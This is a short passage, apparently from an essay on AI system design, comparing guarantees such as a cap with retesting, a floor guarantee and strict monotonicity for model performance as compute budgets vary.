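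A cap with retesting is enough for most products, where the company runs the model, can measure the peak and can correct mistakes. An operator who chooses it accepts a system that isn't robust to scale, which Garrabrant thought tolerable as long as people know they are doing it. A floor guarantee suits a service whose budget will vary widely and whose users can tolerate fluctuations above a known minimum. Strict monotonicity makes sense for irreversible decisions at budgets nobody can test, if someone can supply a proof whose assumptions others can check. It is also a reasonable requirement for code with complete tests or for formal proofs, where a program can recognise the better answer.
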